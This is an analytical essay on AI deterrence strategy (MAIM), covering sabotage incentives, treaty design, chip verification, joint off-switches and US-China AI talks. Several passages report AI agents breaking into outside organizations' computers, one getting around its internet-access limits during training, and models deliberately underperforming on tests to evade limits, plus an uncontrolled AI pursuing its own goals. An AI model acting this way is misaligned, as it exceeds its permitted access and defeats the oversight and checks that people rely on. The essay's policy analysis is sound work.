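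Protecting projects is the opposite of the MAIM recommendation to leave them exposed, and which approach is better depends on how decisive a lead would be. If a lead would bring only a modest and temporary advantage, B can tolerate a well-protected project, and protection removes the temptation to attack. If a lead would be decisive, protecting the project gives B a reason to attack before the defenses are ready.

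### Whether a lead would be decisive

A state seeking a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would need to destroy that power's weapons before they could be used or stop nearly all of them in flight. Fearon doubts that any AI could make either reliable. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time, without being able to test the attack realistically. If an attack required 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9% reliable, all of them would succeed only about 37% of the time. The attacker could add backups, but a single surviving warhead could still destroy a city.

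Fearon suggests that the defender could also respond to improved AI by using more decoys, choosing its plans by physically random methods such as coin flips, and isolating its command systems from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, the defender could move them into large inland lakes. If missile defenses became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. These measures would be dangerous, but they would make domination very hard.

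Fearon argues that even if AI made one country vastly richer, that country could not easily conquer a nuclear-armed rival or coerce it on matters the rival considered vital. His example is North Korea, which has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make an invasion far too risky.

Mazarr expects the advantages of AI to arrive gradually and unevenly, because scientific ideas still have to be tested and weapons still have to be manufactured. He thinks advanced AI will help less in fields such as biology, where cause and effect are complicated and partly random. An article in Lawfare adds that weapons were spreading quickly between countries even before the digital era, and that AI is easier to copy than most weapons.

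Estimates of the current gap support this view up to a point. In 2026, Epoch AI put the lag between the best closed models and the best models anyone can download at about four months. But this estimate covers only released models, and a company may keep a better one to itself. It also measures the gap in time, which could hide a growing gap in ability. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, a four-month lag would equal 40 months of progress at the present pace.

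A speedup from automated research is the main reason to expect a decisive lead. Delaney notes that chips and algorithms could still improve by many orders of magnitude, so automated research might make a lot of progress before reaching any physical limit. The leader could then use its AI to disrupt its rivals' projects and extend its lead. Even if China stole the leader's model, it might not keep up, because it would have fewer chips to run the model on.

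Fearon's argument is strong because it doesn't assume that AI progress will be slow, but it applies only to a state that wants to dominate others without losing its own cities. One reader of Delaney's essay points out that an AI pursuing its own goals might accept a nuclear attack on one of its data centers if it could still win. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a state much better from a rival's obedient superintelligence than from one that nobody controls. Even if Fearon was right, a government mainly worried about loss of control would still have a motive for sabotage.

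Governments will also act on what they believe, and Kreps and colleagues disagree about how to keep those beliefs from causing a war. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which no state knows how close its rivals are, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks the danger is speed, because it leads competitors to cut corners on safety. It is doubtful that a fast race would stay open, because secrecy becomes more valuable as the prize gets closer.

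Neither side currently shows much sign of expecting to lose decisively. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they can stay ahead, and that most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might be content for the United States to reach AGI first if they expected China to put the technology to better use. These beliefs reduce both the danger of escalation and the incentive for sabotage on which MAIM depends.

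### Accidents that look like attacks

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents in their own tests had broken into outside organizations' computers. No government had ordered these intrusions. If a similar agent broke into a Chinese AI laboratory and damaged its work, investigators might trace the attack to an American company, and the American government's denial would sound much like a real saboteur's. An agent could also wreck its own developer's training run, and the developer might blame a foreign intelligence service.

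Expecting sabotage makes this mistake more likely. Suppose investigators find evidence that would appear in 60% of attacks by a state and 30% of accidents involving an AI agent. If they initially put the chance that a state was responsible at 10%, the evidence raises it to only 18%. If they started at 50% because the two governments had been threatening to sabotage each other, the same evidence raises it to 67%. A policy of open threats could therefore lead investigators to mistake an ambiguous accident for an attack.

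Missile strikes leave little doubt about who launched them, but Mueller notes that an attacker may be able to hide or deny smaller operations. Retaliation is then a poor deterrent, since the attacker may expect to escape blame and an innocent rival may be blamed instead. A government that needs to respond quickly may not wait for better evidence. A third country could exploit the confusion, as Russia might by sabotaging an American project and letting Washington suspect China.

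Fearon sees one way this uncertainty might discourage war. If AI makes it easier to get into military networks, a commander whose equipment fails may not know whether an enemy caused the fault or what else will fail. Governments that distrust their own systems may be less willing to begin a complicated attack. This distrust could discourage a planned missile strike, but would do much less to discourage a cyberattack that a government thought it could deny.

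## What rivals could agree on instead

Sabotage is risky even for the side that comes out ahead, so both governments have reason to seek an agreement. In the 2019 climate model by Heyen and colleagues, two countries can avoid a clash by signing either a moratorium treaty or a deployment treaty. The closest AI counterpart of the moratorium is a halt to superintelligence projects until developers know how to control the result, which could take decades. The counterpart of the deployment treaty is development at an agreed pace, with shared control or shared benefits. Heyen and colleagues do not discuss AI, so both counterparts are inferences.

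### Who would want which agreement

In the climate model, the country that wants more cooling always prefers joint deployment to a moratorium, and its opponent often prefers the moratorium. AI rivals' preferences would depend on who is ahead and how dangerous each government thinks the technology is.

Suppose a superintelligence that people could control would be worth 100. If A builds it alone, A gets all 100 and B loses 40, because A can dominate B. If they build it together, each gets 50. If anyone loses control of it, each loses 200. If development halts, both get zero. These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier examples.

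Joint development could be slow and careful. If it carries a 10% chance of losing control, it is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 = 25 to each side. If *p* is the chance that A would lose control while hurrying to finish alone, going alone is worth

100(1 − *p*) − 200*p* = 100 − 300*p*.

| Chance that A loses control alone | Value to A of going alone | A's preferences, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | Alone, joint, halt |
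| 30% | 10 | Joint, alone, halt |
| 40% | −20 | Joint, halt, alone |

B prefers joint development in every row, and would rather have a halt than let A go alone. Both would prefer a halt if joint development carried more than a 20% risk. So the two governments disagree about which treaty to sign only if they disagree about the risk. If A puts that risk at 10% and B puts it at 30%, A wants joint development and B wants a halt, much as in the climate model.

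A real leader would probably refuse an equal split. But B would accept any share above about 22, so A could keep most of the benefits. The leader might also like a halt more than the table implies if the halt preserved its lead. A follower might like a halt if the terms let it catch up to the permitted level.

### When a halt would be worse than going alone

Heyen and colleagues found that a moratorium gives a better combined payoff than a free driver only if the countries disagree strongly. When they disagree less, even B may gain something from A's excessive cooling, because the world is too warm to begin with. A country that lost the AI race could similarly gain if new medicines and cheaper goods reached it.

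In the example, the combined payoff from A going alone is 60(1 − *p*) − 400*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below about 13%. If B gained 20 from A's success instead of losing 40, the limit would rise to about 23%. The warning about moratoriums therefore applies if superintelligence is fairly safe and its owner treats other countries tolerably, but not if a full-speed attempt would probably end in loss of control, as MAIM's proponents expect.

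A halt has other drawbacks. *Against racing to AGI* sets out the case for racing before rejecting it. Part of that case is that safety research may depend on progress at the frontier, because researchers need powerful systems to study and such systems might also help with the research. If so, halting AI development would slow the work that has to succeed before the halt can end. Meanwhile, more countries would reach the permitted level, and each could then try to go further in secret.

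### A danger the builder shares

Heyen and colleagues prove that, without counter-geoengineering, the free driver never prefers a moratorium. It wants the cooling it produces, so only a threat from someone else could make it give that up. In the AI example, however, A prefers a halt to going alone once *p* is above one-third, even if nobody threatens it.

If researchers showed that superintelligence was very hard to control, both rival governments would have cause to stop developing it. This is the best reason to think AI rivals could agree where climate rivals would not, because two governments can agree on every fact about the climate and still want different temperatures.

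A government does not have to believe in an AI takeover to feel this. *Against racing to AGI* lists several catastrophic risks that rest on different assumptions. For example, rapid advances might disrupt one social system after another until they collapse together, or competition might lead people to gradually hand power to AI systems that follow instructions. A government that dismissed one of these risks might still worry about another.

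Shared danger is not enough for an agreement, however. If A expects B to build a superintelligence anyway, A would remove only part of the danger by stopping its own project, and would give up its chance to win. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that racing might be justified against an opponent who was certain to race, but argues that no state can be certain of this and that a state can influence what its opponent does.

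### Why the terms would be harder to write

A climate deployment treaty could specify a number of degrees, but AI has no equivalent unit. Negotiators could limit the computing power used to train a model, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a limit left unchanged for three years would by the end permit models that would have needed about 23 times as much computing at the start. A limit on test scores would account for better algorithms, but a developer could evade it by making its model do badly on purpose.

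Kreps and colleagues think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. They propose alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses. That distinction would be hard to draw, since the same model could write commercial software and plan cyberattacks.

A secret breakout is also more tempting with AI than in Lehmann's model of climate agreements, where a country that cheats gains for one period and then suffers a clash forever. A state that secretly built a superintelligence might never face the later punishment. The less a government fears the technology, the better inspection has to be to deter it. Suppose A thinks the risk of going alone is only 10%, so success in secret is worth 70, compared with 25 for keeping to joint development. If getting caught leaves A with −5, A cheats unless the chance of detection is above 60%. If A thinks the risk is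 30%, going alone is worth only 10, and A keeps the agreement even if nobody is watching.

The benefits may also be hard to divide, because governments can share money and medicines but not a decisive strategic advantage. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in November President Trump repeated his winner-takes-all view of the AI race. The two states could control a system jointly, so that neither could use it without the other's consent. But this would solve the commitment problem only if neither could copy the system or take it over.

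### Checking a project without learning its secrets

Inspectors would probably start by counting chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, so a treaty could require them to register every chip they sell. Inspectors would then visit the declared data centers and compare the chips there with the register. Chips sold before the treaty would be harder to trace.

Checking what the chips were doing would be harder still, because no developer wants to show its weights to a rival. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check without showing inspectors the weights. During training, the chips would regularly record a hash of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights change but can't be used to reconstruct them. The developer would later give its full training record to a computer that both sides trusted, which would repeat randomly chosen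 parts of the training and check that the results matched the hashes. Inspectors would learn whether the record was accurate and whether the training had stayed within the agreed limits.

If the developer had falsified 5% of the record, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of exposing the falsification. But checks at declared sites would not reveal a secret site, however many were made.

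Researchers have demonstrated some of the technology this would require. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so an honest record might not match when someone repeats the work. In 2024 Megha Srivastava and colleagues at Stanford got exact matches across several types of Nvidia chip, though with models thousands of times smaller than frontier models. Some Nvidia chips can already issue a signed report of the software they are running, a feature Nvidia designed for customers who rent computing from a company they don't fully trust. A treaty would need reports that even the government controlling the building that houses the chips could not forge, but in 2025 academic researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the secret keys behind similar reports from server processors.

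Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, because they may need to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. In 2016 physicists at Princeton tested a way to compare two objects with neutrons without recording the details of either, using metal cubes instead of warheads. No rival governments are known to have used a method like this on a frontier AI project, so it remains a proposal at that scale and level of distrust.

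### Switching a project off

A joint off-switch would let either side stop a dangerous project without breaking into it. In one design, each chip would run only if it held an unexpired permit signed by both governments. If permits lasted a week and one government refused to sign the next one, the chips would stop within the week.

This would also help with deterrence. In the earlier example, B had a 56% chance of noticing A's project and stopping it, but needed a chance of more than two-thirds to deter A. A working switch could raise B's chance well above that, with much less risk of escalation than a cyberattack or a missile. But A would have to agree to install it, and would have little reason to agree unless it already preferred an agreement to going alone.

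The cryptography is ordinary, and software companies already sell licenses that expire, but nobody has shown that such a switch would survive a superpower's attempt to remove it. The politics are also difficult. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down from abroad. Nvidia denied this and argued that adding such features would help hackers. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent says China is ordering few of the more advanced H200 chips while it tries to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A switch built only into American chips would not cover Chinese ones.

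### A version of MAIM with many states

A multi-sovereign extension of MAIM, proposed in 2026, would combine inspection, joint development and off-switches. An international organization would gather most frontier computing at a few remote sites, develop AI there and give member states monitored access to it. It would at first be structured like the European Coal and Steel Community, which put key industries of France, West Germany and four other countries under a common authority in the 1950s. A large enough minority of members could force a pause in development even if the organization opposed it.

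Enforcement would begin with the organization restricting a violator's access to its models or computing. Member states could also switch off computing directly, perhaps if 30% of them voted to do so. As a last resort, a state acting alone could attack a site with missiles.

The design would address several of the objections to an informal standoff. Inspectors would have fewer places to watch, and members would share the results. The low voting threshold would also make it hard for a great power and its friends to protect a dangerous project. But in a group of 20, the same threshold would let any six members stop the work, and they could use that power to extort concessions, as an objecting state could with its veto in the climate game.

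The proposal seems too optimistic in assuming that no member would have a rational incentive to defect once the leading AI states had joined. The proposal itself warns that better algorithms could let states develop dangerous AI with less computing power, and a member might then have a strong incentive to try. The leading states would also have to hand over their greatest advantage before anyone knew whether the organization could be trusted. If they refused, the pressure to join would come partly from the same threats of intervention that make MAIM dangerous.

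### The ABM Treaty

MAIM's proponents cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 as a case in which rivals agreed to stay vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union each promised to defend no more than two areas against long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one area. If either country had defended its whole territory, it might have thought it could strike first and then stop whatever missiles the other had left. For a similar reason, MAIM's proponents ask states not to fortify their AI projects.

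Each side monitored the other's compliance with the treaty using its own satellites and other equipment, without inspectors on the ground. Both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or hide what they were building, and a joint commission discussed any doubts. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the Soviet border, where the treaty did not allow radars of that type. The Soviet government claimed for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

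The treaty could survive this violation partly because the radar took years to build and could not defend the country by itself. An AI project could cross a dangerous threshold much faster and without any visible construction.

In December 2001 President George W. Bush, who wanted defenses against missiles from smaller hostile states, gave the six months' notice required to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the United States withdrew in June 2002. Six months was a fairly short time to build a national missile defense. If automated research sped up AI progress tenfold, six months would bring as much progress as five years at the present rate. An AI treaty with the same withdrawal clause could therefore give a state enough time to win the race legally.

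### The Open Skies Treaty

Open Skies, the other precedent, let members photograph each other's territory from unarmed aircraft. Members signed it in 1992, and it entered into force in 2002. A state had to give at least 72 hours' notice before its aircraft arrived, and the host could inspect the aircraft and cameras. The rules limited the detail of ordinary photographs to about 30 centimeters, enough to tell a tank from a truck, so that inspectors could see what they needed without seeing everything. Any member could obtain copies of the photographs.

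Members of the Open Skies Treaty made more than 1,500 flights, but they quarreled over access. Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, and near its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. The United States cited Russian violations when it left in November 2020, and Russia left in December 2021. The treaty continued, but it no longer included the two countries with the most nuclear weapons.

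An AI treaty would need much more intrusive access than aerial photography, and a government could stay in the treaty while closing the sites its rivals most wanted to see. Open Skies is therefore encouraging evidence that rivals will sometimes accept inspection, but only a kind that would not answer the main question about an AI project.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two countries have started talking about AI, though not about limits on superintelligence projects. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes exchanges during trade consultations in September as candid, in-depth and constructive. Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China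 agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House expected it to meet by November.

It is unclear whether that meeting took place. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on November 10 that a summit in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met there on November 19 and discussed AI, but press accounts describe talks between the leaders, not a separate session of the dialogue. The leaders' meeting may have replaced that session.

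After the summit, Bessent announced an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Chinese state media reported that Xi had called on both countries to keep AI under human control. Trump also promised "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has explained what they would be, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) likewise reports that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work.

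An understanding about who orders a military strike does not stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Bessent said the competition would continue. Three days before the leaders met, his government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

The more practical parts of the September agreement may matter more. Bessent expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If both governments used the same tests, they would have part of what a treaty needs to measure capability. The incident channel could also help a government explain that an apparent attack was an accident, though its rival would still have to decide whether to believe it. The leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

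### Pauses by AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. Neither commitment limits how fast the companies develop AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

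The companies have also stopped some work for their own reasons. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, until late August. In September an agent got around the limits on its internet access during training, and OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. After similar break-ins by its own models, Anthropic halted outside tests of their hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

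These pauses support the argument from shared danger, since the companies stopped when they had trouble controlling their own systems. But they are weak evidence that a government would accept a long halt. The companies decided for themselves what to stop and when to resume, and they had customers and reputations to protect.

Neither company attributed its pauses to a threat from a rival state, and no government appears to have said that fear of sabotage made it hold back an AI project. A government that gave in to a secret threat might not admit it. But the American government's public position, as Bessent put it after the Shenzhen summit, is that "we must stay ahead".
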